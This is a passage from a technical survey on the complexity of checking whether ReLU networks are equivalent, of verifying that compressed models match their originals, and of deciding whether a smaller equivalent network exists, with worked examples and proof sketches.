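It then tests whether the kinks within each group cancel. If g is the weighted sum of one node in the group, then the weighted sum of each node i in the group is cᵢ·g for some constant cᵢ. Where g is positive, only the nodes with positive cᵢ are active, so the group contributes P·g, where P is the sum of aᵢcᵢ over those nodes. Where g is negative, only the nodes with negative cᵢ are active, so the group contributes Q·g, where Q is the same sum over those nodes. The kinks cancel exactly when P = Q.

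If P ≠ Q for some group, D is not affine and the networks differ. Other groups cannot cancel the kink along this group's hyperplane, because their hyperplanes meet it in at most a lower-dimensional set. If P = Q for every group, D is affine. The algorithm then evaluates D at the origin and at the n points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. An affine function that is 0 at all n + 1 points is 0 everywhere.

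Take the networks max(0, 2x − 2) and 2·max(0, x − 1). Their difference is

D(x) = max(0, 2x − 2) − 2·max(0, x − 1).

Both nodes have their kink at x = 1, so they form one group. With g = x − 1, the first node has a = 1 and c = 2, and the second has a = −2 and c = 1, so P = 2 − 2 = 0. No node has a negative c, so Q = 0 as well, and the kinks cancel. Since D(0) = 0 and D(1) = 0, the networks are equivalent.

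The last step is necessary because the kinks of two different networks can cancel. For max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − x), P and Q are both 1, so D is affine. Here D(x) = x − 1, which is −1 at x = 0, so the networks differ. The compressed network from the previous section fails at an earlier step. Its kink is at 0.5, while the original's are at 0.4 and 0.6, so there are three groups of one node each, and none of them cancels. With the certificate method, there were 16 certificates to consider for the same pair.

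The algorithm is fast because it examines hyperplanes instead of the regions between them. A network has at most as many hyperplanes as nodes, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Stargalla and colleagues show that counting a network's affine pieces exactly is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula), even with one hidden layer. They also note that Froese, Grillo and Skutella had found a similar zero test for networks with one hidden layer and no biases.

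The test extends to a domain A defined by linear inequalities. If A has full dimension, only hyperplanes that pass through its interior matter, and a linear program can identify them. If A has lower dimension, one first rewrites the networks in coordinates within A.

Restricting the inputs to 0 and 1 is different, because a kink between two permitted inputs need not affect the output at either of them. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with three hidden nodes outputs 0 on all 0/1 inputs. The networks in that proof apply a threshold to the output, but a similar idea works without one. Given positive integers r₁, …, r_N and a target T, let s = r₁x₁ + … + r_N·x_N − T. The expression

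max(0, s + 1) − 2·max(0, s) + max(0, s − 1)

is 1 if s = 0 and 0 if s is any other integer. On 0/1 inputs, this network is therefore zero everywhere exactly when no selection of the integers adds up to T, which is a coNP-complete question. On real inputs the answer is immediate, because the three kinks lie on three parallel hyperplanes and cannot cancel.

### Two hidden layers: coNP-complete

A node in the second hidden layer has its kink on a surface that bends wherever it crosses a first-layer hyperplane. The surface can have exponentially many flat pieces, or be empty because the node never becomes active. Even deciding whether it is empty can be hard.

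The construction of Stargalla and colleagues uses a single second-layer node and resembles R with a lower threshold. Let s_C be the same sum of a clause's literal values as in R. Let T(x) be minus the sum, over all coordinates, of the distance from xᵢ to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Their network is

F(x) = max(0, ε + T(x) − Σ_C max(0, 1 − s_C)).

Inside the unit cube, T(x) equals Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − n/2, so F(x) is the same as max(0, R(x) − n/2 + ε). Outside the cube, T keeps falling as the inputs move away. Each coordinate's part of T takes four first-layer nodes:

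−max(0, −xᵢ) − max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, 2xᵢ − 1) − max(0, 2xᵢ − 2).

It remains to choose ε small enough that F is zero everywhere for unsatisfiable formulas. For clauses of three literals, ε = ¼ works. (The original proof allows clauses of any length and uses 1/(n + 1).)

At a satisfying assignment, T and all the clause terms are 0, so F = ¼. Suppose instead that the formula is unsatisfiable, and let x be any real input. If some coordinate is at least ¼ away from both 0 and 1, then T(x) is at most −¼ and F(x) = 0. Otherwise, every coordinate is less than ¼ from 0 or 1, and rounding gives an assignment that violates some clause. The three literals of that clause are 0 at the rounded input, so each is less than ¼ at x, and s_C is less than ¾. The clause's node then subtracts more than ¼, so F(x) = 0.

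The four-clause formula from the table shows why F includes the term T. At (½, ½) every clause has s_C = 1, so no clause node indicates a violation. With ε = ⅓, which is small enough for two-literal clauses, the network without T would output ⅓ there, although the formula is unsatisfiable. T is −1 at that point, which brings F down to 0.

The two constructions exclude such inputs in different ways. G uses its first hidden layer to set the literal values to 0 at ½, so its clause nodes must be in the second. In F, the clause nodes take the inputs directly while other nodes in the same layer compute the penalty T, so F needs one layer fewer than G.

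The reduction extends to more than two hidden layers by adding two-node layers that pass on the output of F unchanged, then comparing the result with a zero network of the same depth. An earlier reduction by Wang needed a number of layers that grew logarithmically with the number of inputs, so the problem could still have been easy for every fixed depth.

### How running time depends on the number of inputs

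Stargalla and colleagues also derived a lower bound on running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^{o(n)}, where o(n) grows more slowly than n. Their network F has as many inputs as the formula has variables, so an algorithm that could tell in time 2^{o(n)} whether a network with n inputs has more than one affine piece would solve 3-SAT just as fast. They state the bound for counting pieces, but it also applies to equivalence, because F has more than one piece exactly when it differs from the zero network.

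Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm, described in the first section, runs in time 2^{o(n)} and so refutes the hypothesis. The reduction is still correct, but it no longer rules out an equivalence test that fast. The algorithm does not directly provide such a test, because translating equivalence into 3-SAT can greatly increase the number of variables. The coNP-completeness proof is unaffected because it does not use the hypothesis.

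Equivalence is much easier to decide when the number of inputs is small. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists a network's affine regions layer by layer and checks each one. For d inputs and k hidden layers of at most w nodes, the number of regions grows at most like w^{kd}. If d and k are fixed, the algorithm therefore decides in polynomial time whether the network is zero everywhere. But w^{kd} grows quickly with the number of inputs. With two hidden layers of 50 nodes, it is 6.25 million for two inputs and about 10³⁴ for ten.

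Froese and colleagues give evidence that no algorithm for this problem has a running time that is a polynomial with the same exponent for every d, multiplied by a factor that depends only on d. Their evidence is a reduction from multicoloured clique, the problem of deciding whether, in a graph whose vertices have k colours, one can choose one vertex of each colour so that every two chosen vertices are joined by an edge.

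The network has only k inputs, one per colour, and the vertices are numbered so that every pair has a different sum. One group of nodes computes a narrow spike of height 1 wherever an input equals the number of a vertex of its colour. Another group computes a spike of height 1 wherever the sum of two inputs equals the sum for an edge between those colours. The spikes can add up to k + k(k − 1)/2 only if the inputs select a clique. Otherwise, their total is at least 1 lower.

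With three colours and one vertex of each, numbered 1, 2 and 4, the possible edges have sums 3, 5 and 6. If all three edges exist, the input (1, 2, 4) gives 3 + 3 = 6. If one edge is missing, no input gives more than 5. Subtracting 5.5 and applying one more ReLU node produces a network with two hidden layers that is zero everywhere exactly when there is no clique.

It follows that deciding whether a network with two hidden layers computes a non-zero function is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. Most researchers believe that W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter algorithm. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would imply this, but it could be true even if the hypothesis is false, so Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm does not settle whether such algorithms exist. The more precise lower bound of Froese and colleagues, under which listing regions is essentially optimal, did depend on the hypothesis.

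### Generic weights

In the networks used in these hardness proofs, many weights are exactly zero and many nodes have parallel or identical hyperplanes. Networks with less regular weights might be easier to compare, and *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that some are. Those networks have two hidden layers, since the paper counts the output layer as the third.

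Here, weights are generic if they satisfy two conditions. First, the surfaces on which nodes switch on or off must intersect as surfaces in general position do. In a plane, for example, no three of them can meet at one point. Second, products of the weight matrices, restricted to any choice of active nodes, must have the largest possible rank. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution are generic with probability 1.

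For two networks with generic weights and the same layer sizes, equivalence is decidable in polynomial time if the first hidden layer has no more nodes than the network has inputs. Under this bottleneck condition, every combination of non-negative first-layer values occurs for some input. The remaining layers then form a one-hidden-layer network defined on all non-negative inputs, so one can test equivalence by comparing hyperplanes, much as before.

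What remains is to compare the first layers. Reordering the nodes of a layer, or multiplying a node's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, never changes the function. Usually these are the only differences possible between the first layers of two equivalent networks, since each first-layer hyperplane leaves a visible kink in the output. But a hyperplane can be hidden if every second-layer node is inactive along it. Both

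max(0, max(0, x) − 1) and max(0, max(0, x − ½) − ½)

compute max(0, x − 1), although their first-layer kinks are at 0 and ½. A second hidden layer with a single node allows further changes. For example,

max(0, max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) − 1) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, −x₂) − 1)

are the same function. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that shifts and sign changes of these two kinds are the only additional possibilities when a hyperplane is hidden. Their algorithm determines from the signs of the second-layer weights and biases whether one is hidden, matches the visible hyperplanes, and reads off any sign changes without searching through the combinations. It then has to solve only a few linear conditions in one unknown, the size of the shift.

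Hidden hyperplanes are rare in this setting. For networks with ten nodes in each hidden layer and at least ten inputs, the bounds in the paper imply that the function determines the weights, up to reordering and rescaling, for between 99.0% and 99.5% of all weight settings by volume. For most generic networks of this shape, testing equivalence therefore means checking whether two lists of weights match up to these changes.

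This has limited use for checking a compressed model, which usually has different layer sizes from the original. Compression can also destroy genericity, for instance by setting weights to exactly zero. The bottleneck condition excludes many small controllers, such as a network with five sensor inputs and fifty nodes in its first hidden layer.

The polynomial-time result seems to need both conditions. Equivalence is coNP-hard for networks with two hidden layers without the bottleneck. The clique network shows this, since its first layer can be far wider than its input. Equivalence is still coNP-hard with the bottleneck if the weights need not be generic. Gegenfurtner and colleagues take hard instances with d inputs and on the order of d² hidden nodes, and add enough unused inputs to satisfy the bottleneck condition. The weights on the unused inputs are all zero, so the network is not generic.

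It is not known whether equivalence is hard for generic weights without the bottleneck. The authors expect that it is, because the two possible maximum values of the clique network differ by at least 1, so a small enough change to its weights should leave them distinguishable. A proof would need an efficient, deterministic way to make the weights generic. Almost any small random change would work, but nobody has found a method guaranteed to avoid all of the exponentially many exceptional sets of weights.

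## How hard is it to check that a compressed model matches its original?

Compression almost always changes the function a network computes. Pruning removes nodes or connections, quantisation rounds the weights to fewer digits, and distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. Any guarantee therefore has to specify how closely the compressed network must match the original. The main options are to limit the difference between their outputs, to require the same class, or to require the same class only where the original is confident. The first two are coNP-complete to check, like exact equivalence. The third is coNP-hard, but it is not known whether it is in coNP.

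### Three approximate notions

Let N₁ be the original network, N₂ the compressed one and A the set of permitted inputs. The two are ε-equivalent if

for all x in A: ‖N₁(x) − N₂(x)‖ < ε.

The specification must include the norm used to measure the difference between the two models' outputs. If ten outputs each change by 0.05, the difference is 0.05 in the maximum norm, about 0.16 in the Euclidean norm and 0.5 in the sum norm.

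This definition suits a network whose output is a quantity, such as a steering angle. For a classifier, the winning class may be all that matters. Top-1 equivalence requires that

for all x in A: the class of N₁(x) is the class of N₂(x).

Definitions differ in how they treat ties. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) breaks ties in favor of the class with the lower number. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses a one-way condition, under which every class with the largest output in N₁ must also have the largest output in N₂. This condition fails if N₁ outputs (1, 1) and N₂ outputs (2, 1), but holds if the outputs are swapped. The complexity results below are the same under both conventions.

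ε-equivalence and Top-1 equivalence do not imply each other. Take ε = 0.1 and two pairs of networks with constant outputs:

| N₁ | N₂ | Largest difference | ε-equivalent? | Same class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.04 | yes | no |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (6, 4) | 5.4 | no | yes |

In the maximum norm, ε-equivalence preserves the class wherever N₁'s largest output exceeds every other output by at least 2ε, because switching to N₂ lowers that output by less than ε and raises each of the others by less than ε. In the first row, the gap is only 0.04.

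The third notion ignores inputs on which the original is unsure. Many classifiers convert their outputs z₁, …, zₙ into confidences with the softmax function,

softmax(z)ᵢ = e^{zᵢ} / (e^{z₁} + … + e^{zₙ}),

whose values are positive and add up to 1. N₂ is δ-Top-1 equivalent to N₁ if both choose the same class on every input in A where N₁ has a confidence of at least δ, for some δ between ½ and 1. The outputs (0.52, 0.48) give a confidence of about 51%, so with δ = 0.9 the disagreement in the first row would not count.

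Teuber and colleagues propose this notion because pruning nearly always changes some classifications in a large region of inputs, so plain Top-1 equivalence rarely holds there. The guarantee is only as meaningful as the confidence of the original network, N₁, because N₂ must give the same wrong answer wherever N₁ is confidently wrong.

### From input-output verification to ε-equivalence

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* proves that ε-equivalence is coNP-hard by reducing input-output verification to it. The reduction starts with a network N to be verified and a list of linear inequalities describing a forbidden event, such as an input in a certain box with an output above a certain limit.

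1. Write each inequality as "excess ≤ 0", where the excess is an affine function of the inputs or outputs of N.
2. For each inequality, compute max(0, excess + ε).
3. Compute the largest of these values, d_max, by comparing two at a time. The larger of a and b is a + max(0, b − a).
4. Compute d* = max(0, 2ε − d_max). Let N₁ be N itself, and let N₂ output N(x) + d*.

The outputs of N₁ and N₂ differ by d*. d* is at least ε if and only if d_max is at most ε, which means that no excess is positive and the input satisfies every inequality. The networks are therefore ε-equivalent if and only if the forbidden event cannot occur. If we add d* to only one of the outputs, the difference has the same size in all three norms.

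For example, let N(x) = max(0, x) and ε = 0.1, and let the forbidden event be that x ≤ 1 and N(x) ≥ 0.7. The two excesses are x − 1 and 0.7 − N(x).

| x | Excesses | d_max | d* | Forbidden event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.2, −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.7 | −0.3, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes |
| 0.65 | −0.35, 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | no |
| 1.5 | 0.5, −0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | no |

At 0.65 the networks still differ, but by less than ε.

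The 2021 proof that the problem is in coNP has the same gap as the 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues, and Teuber and colleagues close it in the same way, with an activation pattern.

The construction works for any positive ε, so a looser tolerance does not make the worst case easier. Even a rough estimate of the largest difference is hard to compute. If we multiply the violation gadget G from the previous section by 1,000, its output is either zero everywhere or reaches 1,000. An algorithm that estimated the scaled gadget's largest difference from the zero network to within any fixed factor would have to distinguish these cases.

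### Top-1 equivalence and strict inequalities

A certificate that two networks are not Top-1 equivalent consists of an activation pattern for both networks and two classes, k and j. The checker requires k to have the largest output in N₁ and maximises the lead of j over k in N₂. With the one-way treatment of ties, a positive maximum proves a violation. All the constraints are linear, so the check takes polynomial time and Top-1 equivalence is in coNP.

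The hardness proof cannot simply reuse the previous reduction, because it would detect only inputs that satisfy every inequality strictly. Suppose N₁ always chooses class 1 and N₂ outputs (e, −e), where e is the largest excess. If e is negative, N₂ chooses class 2, which violates equivalence. If e is 0, the input still satisfies every inequality, but N₂ has a tie, which does not count as a violation.

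Some hard instances have no such inputs. For the network R from the first section, if the formula is satisfiable, some x in the cube satisfies R(x) ≥ n/2, but none satisfies R(x) > n/2.

Teuber and colleagues therefore first prove that verification is still hard when every inequality is strict. The idea is to surround each satisfying assignment with a small region of solutions. In slightly simplified form, for a formula with m clauses and a positive number τ below 1/(m + 3), the construction is as follows:

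- Clamp each input x to the range from 0 to 1 by computing c = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).
- Require τ − c + max(0, 2c − 1) > 0 for each c. This holds exactly when c is below τ or above 1 − τ.
- Give each clause the sum of its literals' values, capped at 1, and require the total over all clauses to exceed m(1 − τ).

The second condition leaves only inputs that are close to a truth assignment. If that assignment satisfies every clause, each clause contributes more than 1 − τ, so the total exceeds the required m(1 − τ). If the assignment violates a clause, that clause contributes less than 3τ and the others at most 1 each, so the total is below m − 1 + 3τ, which is less than m(1 − τ) by the choice of τ.

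For the three-clause formula in the first section, we can take τ = 0.1, so the total must exceed 2.7. The input (0.05, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05) is close to a satisfying assignment and gives 3. The input (0, 0, 0, 0) violates one clause and gives 2. The input (½, ½, ½, ½) fails the second condition because 0.1 − 0.5 is negative.

We can use these strict inequalities in the pair of networks described above. N₂ outputs (e, −e) and assigns an input to class 2 exactly when the input satisfies all the inequalities. The two classifiers are Top-1 equivalent exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete.

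Wurm's violation gadget G allows a shorter proof because its jump from 0 to 1 permits a strict inequality. Let N₁ output (½, 0) and N₂ output (½, G(x)). If the formula is unsatisfiable, both networks always choose class 1. If it is satisfiable, G reaches 1 on some input, and N₂ chooses class 2 on that input.

Eleftheriadis and colleagues also define a stricter notion of equivalence for systems that rank their outputs, in which the first k places must agree. Checking it is also coNP-complete, because Top-1 equivalence is the case k = 1 and the conditions are still linear.

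### Confidence and the softmax function

Teuber and colleagues prove that δ-Top-1 equivalence is coNP-hard by giving the original network, N₁, the same confidence on every input. With two classes, softmax depends only on the difference between the outputs, and a difference of ln(δ/(1 − δ)) gives a confidence of exactly δ. If N₁ always has this difference, every input meets the confidence threshold, and the property becomes ordinary Top-1 equivalence.

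The logarithm is usually irrational, so the construction uses a slightly larger rational number. For δ = 0.9 the logarithm is ln 9 ≈ 2.197, and a difference of 2.2 gives a confidence just above 90%. The proof works for every δ below 1, and at δ = 1 the property is trivially true because softmax never reaches 1.

The usual proof of membership in coNP fails here. Once we fix an activation pattern, the outputs are affine functions of the input, but the condition that class i has a confidence of at least δ becomes

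Σ_{j≠i} e^{zⱼ − zᵢ} ≤ (1 − δ)/δ.

A linear program cannot express this sum of exponentials, but the problem may still be in coNP. The outputs that satisfy the condition form a convex set, so numerical optimisation can get close to the answer for a single pattern. A proof that the problem is in coNP would also have to bound how many digits the checker needs to decide close cases.

A verifier can avoid the exponentials by using a linear condition that covers every confident input. If class i has a confidence of at least δ, multiplying out the definition of softmax gives

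(1 − δ)·e^{zᵢ} ≥ δ·Σ_{j≠i} e^{zⱼ}.

Every term of the sum is positive, so the inequality still holds if we keep only one of them: (1 − δ)·e^{zᵢ} ≥ δ·e^{zⱼ}. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)) for every j ≠ i.

With δ = 0.9, the winning output must therefore lead every other output by at least 2.197. If N₂ agrees with N₁ on all inputs with such a lead, N₂ is 0.9-Top-1 equivalent to N₁. Replacing the logarithm with a slightly smaller rational number keeps this argument valid and gives a property in coNP.

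With two classes the linear condition is exact. With more, it also admits some inputs on which N₁ is less confident, because several rivals can all be close to the limit. For n classes, the lowest confidence it admits is δ/(δ + (n − 1)(1 − δ)):

| Classes | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 69% | 96% |
| 10 | 50% | 92% |

A proof based on the linear condition is always valid, but a counterexample may be spurious, meaning the original network's confidence at that input is below δ. Teuber and colleagues measured how often this happens with small networks that sort particle jets from CERN's Large Hadron Collider into five classes. They pruned between 10% and 50% of the nodes, retrained the networks briefly and ran 1,600 checks with different thresholds and input regions. Their tool found a genuine counterexample in 1,427 checks, and in 1,375 of these the first candidate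 was genuine. In ten other checks it found only spurious ones.

The approximation was thus rarely the obstacle, because most of the compressed networks really did give a different answer from the original on at least one input in the region where the original was confident. Some were badly damaged. For example, removing half the nodes from the smallest network cut its accuracy from 75% to 37%, even after retraining.

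### Several compressions in a row

Engineers often compress a network in stages, such as by pruning it and then quantising the result. Separate equivalence proofs for each stage can be combined into a proof for the whole compression only if the definition of equivalence being used is transitive.

ε-equivalence is not. With ε = 0.1, a network that always outputs 0 is ε-equivalent to one that always outputs 0.08, which is ε-equivalent to one that always outputs 0.16. But the first and last differ by 0.16. By the triangle inequality, k stages that each stay within ε guarantee only that the total difference is below kε. To keep two stages within ε overall, an engineer can verify each to ε/2. This may reject a good result, because errors can cancel. If the outputs are 0, 0.08 and 0.01, both stages break the limit of 0.05, although the final network is within 0.01 of the original. Comparing the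 first and last networks directly avoids the problem.

Top-1 equivalence is transitive, as Eleftheriadis and colleagues note for their version with a fixed rule for ties. If N₂ always agrees with N₁, and N₃ always agrees with N₂, then N₃ always agrees with N₁. The one-way version is also transitive. Proofs for separate compression stages can therefore be combined, and the result holds for the inputs that every proof covers.

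The confidence-based notion loses this advantage because each stage uses the confidence of a different network. For example, with δ = 0.9, N₁ might put an input in class 1 with 95% confidence, N₂ might put it in class 1 with 60% confidence, and N₃ might put it in class 2. The first stage passes, and the second ignores the input because N₂'s confidence is below δ, so neither stage detects that N₃ disagrees with N₁. One solution is to use the confidence of N₁ throughout, so that the second proof covers every input on which N₁ is confident, but that proof then has to involve all three networks at once.

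### Do similar weights make the comparison easier?

A pruned or rounded network often keeps most of the original's weights, or values close to them. In the worst case this does not help. Let M be the CNF network from the previous section, which counts satisfied clauses and never exceeds their number m, and compare

N₁(x) = max(0, M(x) − m) and N₂(x) = max(0, M(x) − (m − 1)).

N₁ is zero everywhere, and N₂ is the violation gadget G. The two networks have identical weights and differ in only one bias. They are equivalent exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. This follows directly from the gadget, although Wurm does not state it. The same result holds for ε-equivalence with ε = 1, and for Top-1 equivalence if we give both networks a second output that is always ½.

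The one difference can also be tiny. If we multiply the last hidden node's incoming weights and bias by one millionth and its outgoing weight by one million, neither function changes, but the two biases differ by only one millionth.

For pruning, Wurm (2024) studies whether deleting a given set of hidden nodes leaves a network's function unchanged, and reduces equivalence to this question. The question can be hard even when only one node is deleted. Removing the last hidden node of G leaves a network that always outputs 0, so the deletion preserves G's function exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

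Similar weights do give an easily computed upper bound on the difference between two networks' outputs. In the pair above, the changed bias can alter the output by at most 1, so the networks are ε-equivalent for ε = 2 whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The hard cases are those where the bound exceeds ε. On a bounded domain, keeping enough digits when rounding the weights always brings the bound below ε, but the number of digits needed can grow with the network's depth.

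General-purpose solvers may gain little from the two networks being similar. Eleftheriadis and colleagues used such a solver to confirm within seconds that a digit classifier was equivalent to an identical copy, but after they changed two of the 7,960 parameters, the solver reached its ten-minute limit. Specialised verifiers do better by tracking the difference between the two networks layer by layer.

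## How hard is it to tell whether a smaller equivalent network exists?

Nobody has determined the exact complexity of this question. If we specify which nodes to remove, checking that the function stays the same is coNP-complete, like checking equivalence. If we allow any smaller network, the best known upper bound is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. That bound depends on an assumption about the length of the weights, and no matching lower bound is known.

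### Deletion, necessity and minimality

Wurm's 2024 paper separates three questions about a network N. Deleting a set Y of hidden nodes means removing them and their connections without changing any other weights or biases.

| Question | Condition |
|---|---|
| Deletion: is a given set Y superfluous? | for all x, deleting Y leaves N(x) unchanged |
| Necessity: is every non-empty set of hidden nodes necessary? | for every non-empty Y there is an x where deleting Y changes N(x) |
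| Minimality: is N as small as possible? | for every network M with fewer nodes there is an x with M(x) ≠ N(x) |

In a minimal network every set is necessary, since deleting a superfluous set would give a smaller equivalent network. The converse is false. The network

max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

outputs x. Deleting the first hidden node leaves min(0, x), deleting the second leaves max(0, x), and deleting both leaves 0, so every set is necessary. But a network with no hidden nodes can output x directly. The original has no connection from input to output, so pruning alone cannot find this smaller network.

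Sometimes a network's nodes can be removed together but not individually. The network max(0, x) − max(0, x) always outputs 0. Deleting just one of its two hidden nodes changes the output for positive x, but deleting both leaves it at 0. A pruning tool that tests one node at a time would therefore keep both. Testing every non-empty set of hidden nodes would avoid this mistake, but a network with ten hidden nodes has 1,023 such sets.

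### Deletion is as hard as equivalence

An equivalence checker can decide the deletion question directly, by comparing N with the network that remains after deleting Y.

For the other direction, take two networks N₁ and N₂ with one output each. Place them side by side, let d = N₁(x) − N₂(x), and add a last hidden layer with two nodes:

p = max(0, d),  q = max(0, −d).

The output is p − q, which equals d. Deleting p and q makes the output 0 on every input, so the set {p, q} is superfluous exactly when N₁ and N₂ are equivalent. Wurm's version uses a single node without an activation function. Networks with several outputs need one pair of nodes per output. Both translations take linear time, so deletion is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. For networks with one hidden layer, deletion is in P because equivalence is in P.

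Wurm also sketches a reduction from equivalence to the necessity question. The reduction tests nodes layer by layer to find those that always output 0. The sketch does not cover networks that fail the necessity test because of other superfluous nodes, such as the pair in max(0, x) − max(0, x).

The violation gadget G gives a simpler proof that necessity is NP-hard. The proof adds an extra output for every hidden node of G except the last, and passes that node's value to it through ReLU nodes. If each clause contains three different variables, all these values are non-zero on some input, so deleting any of these nodes, or any node that passes on their values, changes an output. Only the last hidden node of G can be superfluous, and it is superfluous exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Every set is therefore necessary exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

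### The upper bound and its gap

A network N is not minimal if there is a smaller network M such that M(x) = N(x) for all x. One can guess M and then check equivalence, which is in coNP, so non-minimality is in Σ₂ᵖ and minimality is in Π₂ᵖ. The same argument, with a guessed set Y in place of M, shows that necessity is in Π₂ᵖ.

The argument for minimality is incomplete because, as Wurm noted in 2026, it assumes that the weights of M have polynomial bit length. M has fewer nodes than N, but its weights could need many more bits. This problem doesn't arise for the necessity question, because Y needs only one bit per node and deletion doesn't change the remaining weights.

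Sälzer and Lange closed a similar gap for counterexample inputs by fixing the activation pattern, which leaves a linear program. Fixing the pattern does not leave a linear program here, because the weights are unknown and successive layers multiply them. Requiring M to match N thus gives polynomial equations in the weights, and solutions of such equations can be irrational or very long to write down. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is $\exists\mathbb R$-complete*, proved that finding weights that fit given data to within an error threshold is ∃ℝ-complete. If ∃ℝ is larger than NP, some solvable training problems have no solution with short weights. This does not show that a smallest equivalent network ever needs long weights. Wurm lists removing the assumption as an open problem.

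One can also change the question by comparing N only with networks whose weights have at most a given number of bits. The Π₂ᵖ bound then holds without further assumptions.

### Minimality with one hidden layer

Deciding whether a smaller equivalent network exists can be hard even where checking equivalence is easy. One example is networks with one input and one hidden layer, compared only with others of the same kind. Each hidden node produces at most one kink, so a function with n kinks needs at least n nodes. Whether n nodes are enough depends on the slopes.

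A node's output is flat on one side of its kink. If there is exactly one node per kink, the function's slope at the far left comes only from nodes that are flat on the right, and it equals minus the sum of the slope changes at their kinks. So n nodes are enough exactly when some of the slope changes add up to minus the far-left slope. Otherwise n + 1 nodes are enough, since two nodes at the same kink, flat on opposite sides, can supply any missing slope.

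For example, the function

5·max(0, 1 − x) − 3·max(0, x − 1) + 3·max(0, x − 2) + 6·max(0, x − 3)

has slope −5 at the far left and slope changes of 2, 3 and 6. Since 2 + 3 = 5, three nodes are enough:

2·max(0, 1 − x) + 3·max(0, 2 − x) + 6·max(0, x − 3) − 3.

Replacing the coefficients 5 and −3 in the original with 4 and −2 leaves the slope changes the same but makes the far-left slope −4. No subset of 2, 3 and 6 adds up to 4, so the network needs all four nodes.

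Deciding whether some integers in a list add up to a target is NP-complete, so minimality is coNP-complete for these networks. This result does not settle Wurm's question, which also allows smaller networks with more layers.

### The comparison with Boolean formulas

Minimising logical formulas is an older problem of the same form. A DNF formula is an "or" of terms, each of which is an "and" of literals. Umans (1998), in *The Minimum Equivalent DNF Problem and Shortest Implicants*, proved that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether a DNF formula has an equivalent DNF formula of at most a given size. Here too, a formula may not be minimal even if every term is necessary. For example, (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ ¬b) is equivalent to a, although removing either term would change the function it computes.

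The minimisation problem for formulas of unrestricted form took longer to classify. In *The complexity of formula minimization*, Buchfuhrer (2008) proved that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, using a reduction that may query a minimisation algorithm several times. In *Propositional formula minimization is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete under many-one reductions*, Jaakkola (2026) published a proof with an ordinary reduction, which the AI model GPT-Sol-6.1 found.

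Buchfuhrer explains that such proofs are difficult because they must include a lower bound. For "no" instances, one has to show that every formula computing the function is large. Jaakkola does this partly by replacing a variable with an "and" of many new variables, so that each occurrence adds a lot to the formula's size. This method fails for networks measured in nodes, because one ReLU node can compute the "and" of any number of 0/1 inputs:

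max(0, x₁ + … + x_r − (r − 1)).

The two problems also differ in that Umans's specifies a maximum size, whereas Wurm's minimality question asks whether the given network is already the smallest. In 2008, Buchfuhrer listed the minimality question for DNF formulas as open and conjectured that it was Π₂ᵖ-complete.

Jaakkola's starting point, succinct set cover, does carry over to a version of the deletion question. In succinct set cover, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, we are given DNF formulas θ₁, …, θₙ with at most three literals per term, such that every assignment satisfies at least one formula. We must decide whether some k of the formulas are enough to guarantee this.

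For each i, write ¬θᵢ in clause form with mᵢ clauses, let Mᵢ be its CNF network, and add the nodes

pᵢ = max(0, mᵢ − Mᵢ(x)),  output = max(0, 1 − p₁ − … − pₙ).

If rounding x gives an assignment that makes θᵢ true, pᵢ is at least 1. If x is a 0/1 assignment that makes θᵢ false, pᵢ is 0. The output is therefore 0 everywhere, and it stays 0 after we delete some of the pᵢ exactly when the remaining formulas cover every assignment. So we can delete n − k of the pᵢ exactly when k of the formulas are enough to cover every assignment.

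It is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether at least a given number of nodes from a given list are jointly superfluous. This follows from Wurm's CNF network, although Wurm does not state it. The result does not settle the necessity question, because a single superfluous node anywhere is enough for that question and the last hidden node in this network is always superfluous.

### Results from 2026

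*NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, 2026) shows that it is NP-hard to compute the minimum number of hidden nodes a network with two hidden layers needs to approximate a given network. This holds for every fixed number of input variables, even one. The error is an average over all inputs, such as the total area between the two networks' graphs.

The proof encodes a truth assignment in the binary digits of one input. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the target is so close to 0 that a network with no hidden nodes approximates it well enough. If the formula is satisfiable, the target is 1 on a small region, and any sufficiently close approximation needs at least d + 2 hidden nodes. The difficulty comes from recognising a function that is almost zero, not from choosing among many small networks. The violation gadget gives a similar result for exact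 equivalence, since G is equivalent to a network with no hidden nodes exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Neither argument proves hardness for the second level.

*The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (Myrisiotis, 2026) studies a closer problem, in which the builder may choose the connections freely but must take every weight and bias from a supplied list, using each entry at most once. This restriction can rule out equivalent networks. For example, max(0, x) = ½·max(0, 2x), but a list containing only 1 and 1 allows the left side and not the right. Because the list is part of the input, the problem of long weights does not arise.

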